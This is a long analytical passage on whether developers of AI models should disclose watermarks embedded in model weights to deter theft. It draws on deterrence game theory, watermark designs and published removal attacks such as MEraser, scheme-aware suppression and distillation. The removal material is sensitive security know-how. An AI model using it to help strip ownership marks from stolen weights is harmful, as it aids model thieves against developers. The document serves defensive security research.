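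The defender can improve on this with a rule that the attacker knows in advance. The captain of every protected flight announces that a marshal is on board. The captain of an unprotected flight makes the same announcement with probability 9/11 and otherwise says nothing. Passengers hear the announcement on 90% of flights, and it is true half the time. An attacker that hears it would gain nothing on average by attacking, so under the usual assumption about ties it doesn't attack. On the other 10% of flights, the attacker can infer from the silence that there is no marshal, so it attacks and the defender loses 2. The defender's average result improves from −0.65 to −0.2, and the attacker's stays at 0.1.

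The attacker knows the coverage and the announcement rule but not whether its own flight has a marshal. If attacking would be worthwhile without a signal, Xu and colleagues prove that the defender gains from signalling exactly when

*defender's gain from a catch × attacker's gain from success < defender's loss from a success × attacker's loss if caught.*

In the example, 1 × 1 is less than 2 × 1. In a zero-sum game the two sides of the inequality are equal, so the defender gains nothing from this kind of signalling. Guo's disguise, however, works best in zero-sum games.

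The defender must also be able to commit to the rule, because on an unprotected flight it would always prefer to announce a marshal. If every captain made the announcement, the attacker would learn nothing from it and would go ahead as before.

The signal works partly because the attacker has already chosen a flight and hears only that flight's announcement. If it could hear all 20 before choosing, it would pick a flight with no announcement. Xu, Freeman and colleagues, in *Signaling in Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, study a leader that faces several types of follower. In one example, an established firm wants to keep a start-up out of its market. It succeeds 55% of the time with the best mixed strategy alone, and 87.5% if it can also tell which type of start-up it faces and send each type a different signal. If every type has to receive the same signal, the leader does no better by signalling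 than by committing to the best mixed strategy. A developer's public statement about its watermark reaches all thieves alike, so it is closer to this case than to the captain's announcement.

### Ambiguity about whether a defence exists at all

A silent developer hides whether there is any watermark. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, analyse a similar secret. A large country is deciding whether to attack a small one that may have built advanced weapons. The small country can admit inspectors, who always discover the truth, or refuse them. Their example is Saddam Hussein, who told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction but refused to remove the doubt, because he thought the truth would encourage his enemies to attack.

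In the model, doves never attack, and hawks attack even if they know the small country is armed. Opportunists attack if they know it is unarmed but hold back if they know it is armed, unless they think its leader is "crazy" and might pass the weapons to terrorists. The large country doesn't know whether the small one is armed or whether its leader is crazy, and the small country doesn't know whether the large one is a dove, a hawk or an opportunist.

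If the small country always reveals whether it is armed, it can't risk being unarmed, so it always tries to build weapons. If it never reveals this, some opportunists hold back because they can't be sure. This "deterrence by doubt" can partly replace weapons, and the country may then arm with a probability below one. But bolder opportunists sometimes attack when the country is armed and proof of its weapons would have stopped them. The small country prefers ambiguity only if the benefit of avoiding attacks while unarmed outweighs the harm from these attacks.

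Deterrence by doubt also requires the country to arm with positive probability. Likewise, a developer's silence can deter thieves only if they believe that silent developers quite often mark their weights. Silence may then protect some unmarked models, but the developer loses the chance to deter bolder thieves from stealing marked ones.

Different attackers may also react in opposite ways to the truth about a defence. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* (Hummel, 2015) models a country facing one adversary that attacks if the country is weak and another that attacks pre-emptively if the country is becoming strong. Keeping its strength ambiguous can then be an equilibrium, depending on how hawkish the adversaries are and how good their intelligence is. A developer may have a milder version of this problem if disclosing a watermark deters amateurs but helps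 experts prepare to remove it.

### If the secret leaks

Everything so far assumes that the defender can keep its secret, but an insider or careful surveillance might uncover it. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) shows that the damage from a leak depends heavily on how the defender has planned. In the paper's zero-sum example, two guards protect four targets. If target 1 or 2 is attacked, the defender gains 1 if that target is guarded and loses 2 if it isn't. For targets 3 and 4, it gains 2 or loses 1. Guarding each of the first two targets 2/3 of the time and each of the others 1/3 of the time gives the defender an average of 0 whichever target is attacked.

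Now suppose the attacker can see whether target 1 has a guard. If the defender always guards either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4, this reveals the whole deployment, and the defender's average result falls to −4/3. Spreading the same coverage over all six possible pairs reduces the loss to 8/9. The best plan reduces it to 1/3 by always guarding target 1 and randomising the second guard among the other three, so the attacker learns nothing from looking at target 1. If there is no leak, this plan still does 1/3 worse than the original.

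Some leaks about a defence do little harm. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) measured what an attacker gains from learning only whether an image classifier has a defence. The attacker uses a stand-in model to alter images so that the classifier mislabels them. On the CIFAR-10 image set, attacks on defended classifiers reduced accuracy by 8.1 percentage points when the stand-in also had a defence and by 2.5 points when it didn't.

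Yet in their game-theoretic comparison, an attacker who knew whether the target was defended gained an average of just 0.46 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.33 on the larger ImageNet. When the attacker could also choose among nine attacks, the gain was 0.18 points on ImageNet and nothing on CIFAR-10, probably because a sensible attacker already expects a defence. Their game is zero-sum, so it leaves out any deterrent benefit from disclosure. Even so, if thieves already assume that weights carry marks, confirming it may help them little.

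### What an attacker infers from silence

A rational attacker will wonder why a developer says nothing about its watermark. Suppose developers could prove how strong their watermarks were at no cost and without harming themselves. The developer with the strongest watermark would publish its proof. The developer with the next strongest would do the same, so that nobody mistook its watermark for a weaker one, and so on until only developers without a watermark stayed silent. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

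Secrecy avoids this problem in the police example because the strong station wants to look weak. The small country in Baliga and Sjöström's model has a different reason to keep quiet. If it reveals its weapons, the large country may conclude that its leader is crazy and attack. If the large country isn't very afraid of a crazy leader with weapons, unravelling returns and full disclosure is the only equilibrium. A developer with a strong watermark would likewise need a reason to hide it, such as the risk that proof of the mark would help thieves remove it.

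Silence can even be a sign of strength. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) models a state that may or may not be willing to fight and can stage costly displays such as military exercises. Normally a display is convincing only if it costs too much for an unwilling state to imitate. But if the state commits to a rule about displays before it knows whether it will be willing to fight, and its opponent knows the rule, even the cheapest visible display is informative.

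If the state is likely to be willing, the cheapest rule is to stage the display only when it is unwilling. The opponent then takes silence as a sign that the state is willing. Without enforcement, an unwilling state would save its money and stay silent too, so Sawada and colleagues suggest that laws or automated systems could enforce the rule. A state does better to use a different approach if it can make backing down damaging enough to itself. A developer's silence could work in the same way only if thieves knew the rule behind it, and they can't know it if the developer has never said anything about watermarks.

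## How weight watermarks are embedded, read and removed

Information about a watermark helps a thief only if the thief can use it to remove the mark or prevent its detection. How far the thief can do this depends on how the mark works. Marks read from the weights fail in different ways from marks read from the model's answers.

### Marks read from the weights

The mark that Brown and colleagues designed for stolen weights is a *spread-spectrum* watermark, which spreads a signal so thinly over many weights that none of them looks unusual. To embed one bit, the developer's key picks out *R* weights and gives each a secret sign *s*, either +1 or −1. The bit *b* is also +1 or −1. Each chosen weight *w* then becomes

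*w′ = w + γ × b × s,*

where γ is a small amplitude. To read the bit, the owner multiplies each chosen weight by its secret sign and takes the average:

*average of (s × w′) = γ × b + average of (s × w).*

The last term is noise from the original weights. Because the signs are random, its positive and negative parts mostly cancel. Its typical size is σ/√*R*, where σ is the standard deviation of the weights.

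Suppose four weights are 0.03, −0.01, 0.02 and −0.04, with secret signs +, −, − and +. Their signed average is −0.005. To embed the bit +1 with an amplitude of 0.01, the developer changes them to 0.04, −0.02, 0.01 and −0.03, which raises the signed average by 0.01, to 0.005. With so few weights, the noise (the original average of −0.005) is half as large as the signal. With 10,000 weights and a σ of 0.02, the noise shrinks to about 0.0002. An amplitude of 0.0012 is then six times the noise, although it changes each weight by only 6% of σ. An unmarked model would produce an average that high about once in a billion tests, and someone who tries the wrong signs on the marked model sees only noise.

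Random damage does little to such a mark. If a thief added independent noise as large as the weights' spread, which would almost certainly ruin the model, the signal would still be 4.2 times the noise. Rearranging the weights is a greater danger, because some parts of a network can be reordered or rotated without changing what the model does, and the key then no longer lines up with the weights. An owner who still has the original weights can try to realign the stolen copy with them before testing for the mark.

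Brown and colleagues set the amplitude at 6σ/√*R*, as in the example. They protect the 128-bit message about time and place with an error-correcting code that adds 64 check bits. They also make the mark orthogonal to the direction in which a sample of training data would push the weights, so that later training is less likely to overwrite it. Once the weights and sample data are loaded, the calculation takes 0.1 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip, which is fast enough that a developer could give every server's copy its own mark.

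Brown and colleagues tested the mark by fine-tuning the marked model, which means training it further on a small amount of new data. After 1.2 million tokens (words or pieces of words), fewer than 3% of the embedded bits were wrong, and the decoder recovered the whole message. The margin isn't large, because a code with 64 check bits can repair about seven wrong bits. That is 1.4% of a full 511-bit block, or 3.6% if the developer shortens the block to the 192 bits the message needs.

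However, a developer that keeps a list of the messages it has embedded can prove ownership with far fewer correct bits than decoding requires. It can compare the damaged bits with each entry on the list. Even with 20% of the bits wrong, a full block would match the right entry in about 409 of 511 places, while an unrelated model would match in about 256, give or take 11.

Brown and colleagues state that they did not test deliberate removal. Their fine-tuning test is also mild compared with their own theft scenario. They trained a small model on a billion tokens to restore it after compressing it 16-fold, which is more than 800 times as many tokens as in the watermark test. A thief who followed that plan would strain the watermark far more, even without trying to remove it.

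### Marks read from the model's answers

If the owner can only send questions to a suspect model, the mark has to show in its replies. The usual method is to train the model on secret pairs of questions and answers, so that a *trigger* question produces a prearranged answer. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente et al., 2025) reviews several designs. One, EditMF, stores facts about nonexistent novels in the model. The owner later asks who the protagonist of such a novel is, and only a copy of the marked model should answer correctly. Another, Chain & Hash, pairs unusual questions with words that a cryptographic procedure chooses at random.

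The strength of this evidence depends on how many triggers work and how likely an unrelated model is to give the same answers. Suppose an owner has 16 triggers, and an unrelated model has a 1% chance of giving the expected answer to each. It would match three or more about once in 2,000 tests, and five or more about once in 2.5 million. An owner can therefore lose most of the triggers and still have a strong case. If the expected answer is a randomly chosen word, the chance of a match is much lower than 1%, so with good triggers even two or three matches would be hard to attribute to chance.

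A mark can also show in ordinary answers, without a trigger. Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari (2025), in *GaussMark*, add a little random noise ξ to one layer of the model and keep the noise as the key. To test a text, the owner calculates its gradient *g*, which describes how each of those weights would have to change to make the text more likely. If the marked model wrote the text, the noise and the gradient tend to point the same way. The test measures this by

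*ψ = (ξ · g) / (σ × length of g),*

where σ is now the standard deviation of the added noise. This is correlation again, but the owner needs only the text, the prompt and its own copy of the model.

If the text is unrelated to the key, ψ follows the standard normal distribution, whoever or whatever wrote it. The owner can therefore choose the false-positive rate in advance. A threshold of 3.09 gives a rate of one in 1,000, and 4.75 gives one in a million. Few trigger schemes can guarantee a false-positive rate, because nobody knows exactly how likely an unrelated model is to produce a given answer.

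GaussMark is mainly meant to trace text, and Block and colleagues describe it as fairly robust to inserting, deleting or replacing words and to translating the text into another language and back. They also found it somewhat less detectable and less robust than a well-known output watermark, but less harmful to the text. *MarkTune* (2025) builds on GaussMark to improve the balance between quality and detectability. For a stolen model, it matters more whether the mark survives changes to the weights.

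### Ordinary handling

Thieves may damage a mark without meaning to by fine-tuning the model, quantising it (storing each weight with fewer bits), pruning it (deleting the weights or neurons that seem least useful) or merging it with another model.

Several recent marks survive much of this in their designers' own tests. *LineageMark* (2026) reads several successive marks from one model's weights. All four marks in its tests survived five light forms of fine-tuning, quantisation to 8 bits, and random pruning of 40% of the weights. After quantisation to 4 bits, more than 90% of each mark was still readable.

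Two other schemes watermark mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) recovered every mark from the weights after two common quantisation methods reduced them to 2 bits each, and after a third reduced them to 3 bits. *PathMark* (2026) kept a success rate of about 90% after 25% pruning, and also survived up to 30 rounds of fine-tuning on new data.

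*Survival* in the deterrence formula is the probability that the owner can still recognise the copy, which is different from these percentages. An owner who can read 90% of a long mark will recognise the copy almost every time, and one who can read a third of it may still do so. Survival is therefore usually close to one or zero for any particular treatment, and most of the uncertainty is about which treatment the thief will use.

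Whether a weaker detection result counts as survival depends on how sure the owner has to be. *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (2026) tests a mark called CAMOMARK on three families of model and counts it as detected if an unmarked model would give as strong a result less than 5% of the time. At the lower of two marking levels, the mark in Pythia disappeared after long enough fine-tuning and after pruning. At the higher level, it survived all the fine-tuning and pruning tests. In the weakest of those pruning results, however, an unmarked model would do as well about once in 54 tests, which meets the paper's threshold but would be weak evidence for accusing a company of theft.

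*MEraser* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of several kinds of handling on three trigger marks designed by other researchers. The marks were Instructional Fingerprint, whose triggers use a fixed instruction to decrypt a message; UTF, whose triggers use tokens that were rare in the model's training data; and Chain & Hash. The table gives the percentage of triggers that still worked in Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion weights.

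| Treatment | Instructional Fingerprint | UTF | Chain & Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Fine-tuning on 300 examples | 100 | 75 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples | 100 | 3 | 0 |
| Pruning (range over four methods) | 50–100 | 0–81 | 30–70 |
| Merging with a mathematics model | 0 | 0 | More than 50 |
| MEraser, a removal method | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary treatments such as fine-tuning and merging can erase one mark and leave another intact. Chain & Hash vanished after fine-tuning on 300 examples but mostly survived merging, while Instructional Fingerprint did the reverse. A thief who doesn't know which mark a model carries can't rely on either treatment alone, though combining them might well be enough.

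### Removal without knowing the mark

MEraser, in the last row, is Zhang and colleagues' own method. Their attacker doesn't know the triggers, the expected answers or which layers hold the mark. The attacker trains the model further in two short stages, using 900 examples in total. The first stage breaks the learned associations, and the second repairs the damage to the model. In Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and AmberChat-7B, this reduced the success rate of all three marks from 100% to 0%.

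How much removal harmed the model depended on the mark. Zhang and colleagues measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Removing Instructional Fingerprint raised perplexity from 4.8 to 7.3 in Llama and from 4.3 to 9.1 in AmberChat, although scores on standard language tasks fell only slightly. In the other six cases, perplexity ended up lower than in the marked model, probably because embedding the mark had done some harm. Zhang and colleagues also trained a removal add-on once, on an unmarked model, and attached it to marked ones. It erased most of the marks, but in one case 37.5% of UTF's triggers still worked.

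The method works only on trigger marks, but it requires no more specific knowledge of the mark. Trigger marks are common in the published literature, so a careful thief could use the method as a precaution on any stolen model, whether or not the developer had mentioned a watermark. Keeping marks this weak secret therefore does little to help them survive. Retraining a frontier model would cost more than retraining the much smaller models in these tests, but a thief who can run one can probably afford to retrain it on 900 examples.

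Zhang and colleagues did not test MEraser on marks that the owner reads directly from the weights. MEraser breaks learned associations between questions and answers. These marks don't depend on such associations, so MEraser may not affect them.

### What knowledge of the scheme adds

Nasery and colleagues assume a better-informed thief, who holds the weights, runs the model as a service and knows exactly how the scheme creates its test questions, but not the random choices that produced the questions in use. This corresponds to a public scheme with a secret key. They tested ten schemes, including eight that plant a mark and two that look for natural quirks in an unmodified model.

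For eight of the ten schemes, the best attack made every test question fail. The failure rate was 94% for EditMF and 65% for a scheme that biases word choice in certain subject areas. The model usually lost less than 10% of its performance on four standard benchmarks, and often less than 5%.

The attacks exploit weaknesses common to whole families of schemes. Many owners check for an exact answer, so the host can evade the check by blocking the model's most likely reply. Marked models also give their planted answers unusually high probability, so the host can tell when to interfere. Some test questions are gibberish that a simple filter can catch, and some statistical marks leak into ordinary answers, where a host can learn their pattern.

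Even when an attack suppresses most of a watermark's test answers, the remaining ones can still expose the thief. In the detailed test of Chain & Hash, the attack suppressed 95% of 128 test questions under a lenient matching rule. That would leave about six correct answers, and six matches with randomly chosen words would be hard to explain by chance. The scheme that biases word choice leaves even more evidence. After the attack, 35% of its test answers still passed a test that an unmarked model should pass only 1% of the time. The host's best chance of avoiding detection would be to work out which subjects the test questions came from and refuse questions on those subjects.

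These attacks also leave the mark in the weights, so they work only while the thief controls the software around the model. If the thief publishes the weights, or an ally of the owner obtains them, the triggers work again. MEraser, in contrast, removes the mark permanently.

For Chain & Hash and Instructional Fingerprint, which appear in both studies, knowing the scheme helped the attacker very little because blind removal had already reduced both to zero. Knowing the scheme did give the attacker another way to avoid recognition, one that required no retraining.

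Knowledge of the scheme mattered more in an older study of image classifiers. Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, tested eleven schemes, all claimed to be robust, against a large collection of attacks. One was an early scheme by Uchida and colleagues, which embeds bits in the weights and reads them with a secret projection, much as a spread-spectrum detector does. Only one attack that modified the existing model removed this mark, and Lukas and colleagues had designed it around how the scheme encodes its bits. Fine-tuning, pruning and the other general-purpose modifications all failed. Reordering the neurons removed the mark of a second scheme, DeepSigns. An attacker that knows the scheme depends on their order can do this without any loss.

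A thief who didn't know the scheme could still get rid of Uchida's mark by training a replacement model, but this took much longer. The time saved by knowing the scheme may matter as much to a thief as whether removal is possible.

Designers of newer schemes do test attacks tailored to them. *PathMark* finds that an attacker who adds enough noise to the routing between sub-networks to remove the mark also destroys the model's usefulness. That is encouraging, but the designers of the eleven schemes in the 2021 study also claimed robustness, and none of the schemes withstood every attack. Nasery and colleagues leave attacks on marks read from the weights to future work, and Brown and colleagues did not try to remove theirs. The marks best suited to stolen weights are thus among the least tested against attackers who understand how they work.

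The NeurIPS 2024 contest "Erasing the Invisible" offers a template for testing whether secrecy makes a watermark harder to remove. Entrants removed hidden watermarks from images, knowing the marking method in one track but not in the other. The results would be only a loose guide to model weights, because an attacker can redraw a picture and check it by eye, whereas a stolen model has to keep working on tasks that nobody has tried yet.

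An attacker may learn part of the key as well as the scheme. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) considers an attacker who learns half of the owner's test material and fine-tunes the model to forget it. With enough training, the leaked tests stopped working entirely. But the tests that hadn't leaked retained stronger evidence when the designers spread the signal over more separate parts, such as eight instead of four. An owner can therefore limit the damage from a leak by dividing the key and never using all of it at once. *iSeal* (2025), a scheme designed for a hostile host, accepts approximately correct answers and corrects errors in them. It reports successful recognition even when test prompts leak and the host alters the replies.

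### Removal with a detector at hand

A thief with a working detector can check after each round of treatment whether the watermark is gone. Suppose each round has an even chance of removing the mark and reduces the model's performance by 1%. Without a detector, a thief who wants to be 97% sure needs five rounds and loses about 5% of performance. With one, the thief stops as soon as the test comes back negative, after two rounds on average, and loses about 2%. The detector also removes the remaining doubt, which might otherwise have deterred the thief.

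The thief's confidence would be justified only if the owner had no other test. If the owner kept a second mark with a separate key, the thief could learn nothing about it from the public detector.

The published experiments on language models don't measure how large this advantage is in practice, because most of their attackers succeed without it. *The Fragility of Trigger-Tag Mechanisms for Misuse Detection in Open-Weight LLMs* (Aremu, Baser and colleagues, 2026) studied related tags meant to expose misuse, and its attacks reduced detection to as low as 0% without consulting a detector. A detector would probably help most against strong marks, where attempts made without one often fail and the thief can't tell which have worked.

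### Distilling the stolen model

A thief can also avoid the mark by training a new model on the stolen model's answers. The new model has its own weights, and perhaps a different architecture, so it doesn't inherit a mark that the owner reads from particular weights. It would learn a trigger only if the training questions included that trigger or something close to it. A mark that shows in ordinary answers is more likely to carry over. Nasery and colleagues used common English words to prompt a model whose mark was meant for a single subject area, and about 35% of the resulting texts carried a detectable signal.

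Lukas and colleagues found this kind of attack the most effective against most of the image schemes they tested. Retraining from scratch took at least as long as training an ordinary model, which was 100 hours on one chip for ImageNet, the larger image set. Starting from a model already trained for another task cut the time to about a quarter and still removed almost all the marks. The attacker also needed at least 500,000 images to come close enough to the original's accuracy. A few schemes resisted one version of the attack but failed against another.

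A thief who distils a stolen frontier language model to remove its watermark would need enough computing power to train a capable new model as well as to run the stolen one. The thief would have some advantages over an outsider who distils through a paid service, because they could ask unlimited questions without supervision and see the exact probabilities behind each answer. But the new model would still be an imitation, so the thief would lose part of the advantage of stealing the weights. A watermark therefore makes theft less profitable even if a thief can remove it by distillation.

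### Games between marker and remover

Lukas and colleagues model this contest as a zero-sum game. The defender chooses its watermark's settings, and the attacker chooses a removal method and its settings. The attacker knows the watermarking scheme but not the defender's settings. The attacker's payoff is the cleaned model's accuracy if removal succeeds and zero if it fails. Removal counts as successful only if the model loses no more than five percentage points of accuracy.

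The attacker won against all eleven schemes, and the models lost less than one point of accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and at most three points on ImageNet. No single attack removed every mark, but combinations did. These were image classifiers from 2021, so the figures are weak evidence about current language models. The results still show that a scheme can withstand the attacks its designers thought of and fail against an unfamiliar one.

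Huang and Wu (2025), in *A Game Between the Defender and the Attacker*, drop the zero-sum assumption. The defender chooses how strongly to mark the model at the same time as the attacker chooses how hard to attack it, and both lose if the model stops working well. If each has only two options, both may randomise, as in the inspection game without commitment. The analysis is purely theoretical, and its simple linear costs make it more useful for understanding the problem's structure than for making numerical predictions.

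In Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *An Information Asymmetry Game for Trigger-based DNN Model Watermarking*, the defender moves first and keeps the trigger secret. The attacker then decides what fraction *k* of the neurons to prune. The mark's success rate falls from its starting value *W* to at most

*W × e^(−ak) + a small remainder,*

where *a* measures how efficiently pruning hits the mark. Efficiency rises when the attacker puts more effort into locating the mark and falls when the trigger is more complex. Each further unit of pruning costs the attacker a fixed amount *c* in accuracy and effort, so it stops when the benefit no longer covers that cost. If the attacker values removal at *v* per unit of success rate, and pruning is worthwhile at all, the success rate left at that point is

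*c / (v × a),*

plus the remainder. An attacker who can target the mark twice as efficiently therefore leaves half as much of it. If even the first bit of pruning costs more than it gains, the attacker leaves the mark alone.

Huang and colleagues tested this on a small image classifier. Pruning 5% of the neurons lowered the trigger's success rate only from 90.4% to 85.0%, while accuracy fell from 79.5% to 78.9%. The efficiency *a* was about 1.25 in the layer they studied most closely and 7.3 in the most vulnerable one. If the curve held well beyond the range they tested, halving the mark would take 55% of the neurons in the closely studied layer but only 10% in the most vulnerable one. An attacker who knows which layer is most vulnerable can therefore weaken the mark with much less damage to the model.

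How widely to spread a mark is less clear. Huang and colleagues conclude that sparser marks are more robust, but according to their formula, a mark concentrated in fewer neurons is easier to prune. The formula supports spreading the mark out, as Brown and colleagues do.

All three games begin after the theft, when the attacker already has the model. By then, information about the mark can't deter the theft and can only help the attacker remove the mark. A model of deterrence has to start before the theft and include, among the thief's reasons not to steal, the money and performance the thief expects to lose by removing the mark.

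## Which parts of a watermarking scheme can be published

Cryptographers usually assume that an attacker knows everything about a cipher except its key. The rule goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), which lists six requirements for a military cipher. One is that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that its capture by the enemy does no harm.

Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean hiding the tables, codebooks and machines, not the key. So many people had to handle this equipment that any battle might expose it. He wanted the army to accept only a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy.

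### The case for a public method

Much of this applies to watermarks. The engineers who embed a mark and the people who look for stolen copies all have to know the method. Any of them may change jobs, and some thieves are insiders. If the mark's safety depends on hiding the method, one leak endangers every marked copy. The 2025 survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* warns that image watermarks that rely on a secret method become trivial to detect, forge or remove once someone discloses it.

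Outsiders also find flaws that designers miss. Kerckhoffs was amazed that professors recommended, for wartime use, ciphers that an experienced codebreaker could solve in under an hour. Watermark designers have missed flaws too, as Lukas and colleagues showed when they defeated all eleven image schemes they tested.

A match is also better evidence if the owner fixed the method in advance, because an owner who can choose the test after seeing the suspect model can keep trying tests until one matches. If a test wrongly matches an unrelated model once in 1,000 tries, an owner who runs it with 1,000 different keys has a 63% chance of at least one false match.

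A developer can follow Kerckhoffs's rule and still keep its watermark secret, because the rule only requires a design that would remain secure if it were published.

### Why a watermark is not a cipher

Someone attacking a watermark already holds the marked object and only has to spoil the signal, whereas someone attacking a cipher has to read a message, and a partly correct key usually reveals nothing. *Watermarking Is Not Cryptography* (Cox, Doërr and Furon, 2006) calculates how much easier this difference makes it to attack spread-spectrum marks, the type that Brown and colleagues use for stolen weights.

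The key to such a mark includes a list of secret signs. In studies of images, an attacker who had about 70% of the signs right could remove the mark without visibly harming the picture. A list of *n* signs therefore gives only about as much protection against guessing as a cipher key of 0.12*n* bits. For 256 signs, that is a 31-bit key, and a computer can quickly try every key of that length.

Weight watermarks can avoid this problem because models have so many weights. By the same formula, 10,000 signs are equivalent to 1,200 bits, far too many for an attacker to find by searching. The greater danger is that the attacker works out the signs from evidence. Cox and colleagues note that marked material leaks information about its key, so an attacker with many pictures marked in the same way can gradually estimate the key.

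A thief with two differently marked copies of a model can learn much more about the marks than a thief with one, because subtracting one copy's weights from the other's cancels the model and leaves only the marks. An unmarked original would be even more useful, because subtracting it from a marked copy would expose that copy's mark directly. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* therefore assumes that the owner keeps the original weights confidential and releases only marked copies.

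Kerckhoffs also required that the correspondents be able to change the key whenever they wished. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, call this the part people often forget. A watermark can't meet this requirement once a thief has the model, because the developer can't put a new mark into weights on someone else's server.

Some attacks don't involve the key. *Why Watermarking is Nonsense* (2004) argues that most schemes protect only objects close to the marked one, but would need to protect every valuable variation of it. A model distilled from stolen weights is one such variation.

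### What "secure given the scheme" can mean

An attacker can forge a watermark without being able to read its message. *Secure Seed-Based Multi-bit Watermarking for Diffusion Models from First Principles* (Gesny and Giboulot, 2026) shows this for watermarks that trace AI-generated images to the user who requested them. The attacker in the paper knows the whole scheme except the key and wants to frame another user. Two existing schemes encrypt the user's identity, so the attacker can't read it. But the attacker can copy the encrypted identity from one of the victim's images into a new image, and the detector will then attribute the new image to the victim.

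Gesny and Giboulot therefore measure security by how many marked samples an attacker needs in order to estimate the key well enough to forge a mark more often than by blind chance. They write this number as

*N = η × L,*

where *L* is the number of dimensions in which the detector looks for the mark and η is the scheme's *security ratio*. With 1,000 dimensions and a ratio of 2, the attacker needs 2,000 samples. *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images* (2026) uses a similar definition. It treats as a separate problem whether an attacker can fool the decoder with small, carefully chosen changes to an image.

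Both definitions concern forgery, whereas someone who steals weights wants to remove the mark. For theft, it is more useful to compare how much performance the thief must sacrifice to remove the mark when they know the scheme and when they don't. The closer these two losses are, the less a developer risks by publishing. But they can also be close because removal sacrifices little performance either way, as it does for many trigger marks, and then the developer has little worth announcing.

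*Kerckhoffs-Compliant Watermarking for Physical Design IP Protection* (2026) describes a scheme that hides marks in a computer chip's layout and makes everything public except the key. An attacker without the key can either disturb a large share of the places where a mark might be, or look for physical features that reveal the marked places. The paper measures how both attacks affect the mark and the quality of the chip. Each design stage has its own key, so someone who learns where the marks are at one stage learns nothing about the others.

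### The SDMI challenge

In 2000, the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium of music companies developing technology to prevent piracy, invited the public to break six of its technologies. Four were watermarks whose methods were secret. The challenge ran from 15 September to 8 October.

For each watermark, entrants received a song without the mark, the same song with the mark, and a different marked song. They had to make the mark in the third song undetectable without spoiling the sound. They could check online whether they had succeeded, but SDMI told them nothing about how it stored or detected the marks.

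Craver, McGregor and colleagues report in *Reading Between the Lines* that they defeated all four watermarks, and the checker confirmed this. For one of them, they measured how marking had changed the first song and reversed that change in the other, which took almost no understanding of the scheme. They suspected only later that the mark consisted of faint, rapidly changing echoes. They then knew enough to search for patents and found one that appeared to describe the scheme. It added little to what they had already worked out, but it suggested that the echoes' delays changed in discrete steps. With that hint, they found that the delays changed about every fiftieth of a second, in a pattern that seemed to repeat every 16 steps. Another mark depended on sounds near 1,350 hertz, and raising or lowering the pitch by about a quarter tone defeated it.

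Secrecy failed within about three weeks, although some people disputed whether every attack preserved the sound well enough. The entrants had a matching unmarked original and a working detector, both of which a weight thief would usually lack. But Craver and colleagues point out that a real pirate would have known more than they did. For example, if SDMI had gone ahead, pirates could have bought players containing the detector and taken them apart. A developer can keep its weight detector in-house, so the case is stronger evidence against giving out a detector than against keeping a marking method secret.

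SDMI offered a small payment to successful entrants who signed a confidentiality agreement, but the researchers turned it down so that they could publish. On 9 April 2001, a lawyer for the SDMI Foundation warned them that publishing could expose them to legal action under US copyright law, according to Stereophile's *SDMI Applies Legal Pressure to Suppress Hacks*. On 26 April, one of the researchers, Edward Felten (2001), announced at a workshop in Pittsburgh that they would not present the paper. They later presented it at the USENIX Security Symposium, as IT World Canada reported. A public challenge can show that a watermark is strong only if those who break it are free to say so, because otherwise nobody can tell whether silence means that the attacks failed.

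### A contest with a secret half and a public half

A later contest, "Break Our Watermarking System", tested the effect of publishing a method more directly. Barni and Piva describe it in *Proceedings of the 2nd WAVILA Challenge (2nd WaCha)* (2007), published by ECRYPT, a European network of cryptology researchers. Entrants had to remove the marks from three greyscale images while changing the images as little as possible. The organisers kept the method secret for three months, then named it and let the contest run for another three. Entrants could use an online detector throughout.

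| | Method secret | Method public |
|---|---|---|
| Images submitted | 72,074 | 721,734 |
| Successful removals | 10,034 (13.9%) | 20,666 (2.9%) |
| Entrants who cleaned all three images | 10 | 17 |
| Best average image quality | 39.2 decibels | 58.1 decibels |

Quality is higher when the cleaned image is closer to the marked one, and the organisers required at least 30 decibels. After they published the method, the best result improved by 19 decibels, so the squared error fell to about a 77th of its earlier value.

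That improvement came from one entrant, Andreas Westfeld, who submitted a huge number of images and said he made only limited use of the published method. The next best result in the public half was 36.8 decibels, worse than the best in the secret half. A team at the University of Vigo achieved about the same quality as Westfeld without using the method.

Access to the detector made a clearer difference. When the organisers allowed only 30 submissions a day, entrants cleaned only one of the three images. The organisers then raised the limit to 5,000, and by the end of the secret half ten entrants had cleaned all three. Barni and Piva still believe that knowing the method helps, but they warn that the size of the benefit needs careful assessment. The two halves also attracted different people, and those in the second could learn from the first. Even so, the contest suggests that a developer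 risks much more by releasing a detector than by publishing a scheme.

### Making an announcement believable

A developer can prove that it chose its key before a certain date without revealing the key. It does this with a *cryptographic commitment*, for example by publishing

*c = H(owner, model, key, message, r),*

where *r* is a long random number and *H* is a hash function, which turns any input into a short string of fixed length. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from *c* to the key, and changing even one bit of the input produces a completely different string. If the developer later needs to prove ownership, it reveals the inputs to a judge, who recalculates *c* and checks the date. The random number stops a thief from testing guesses about the key against the published string.

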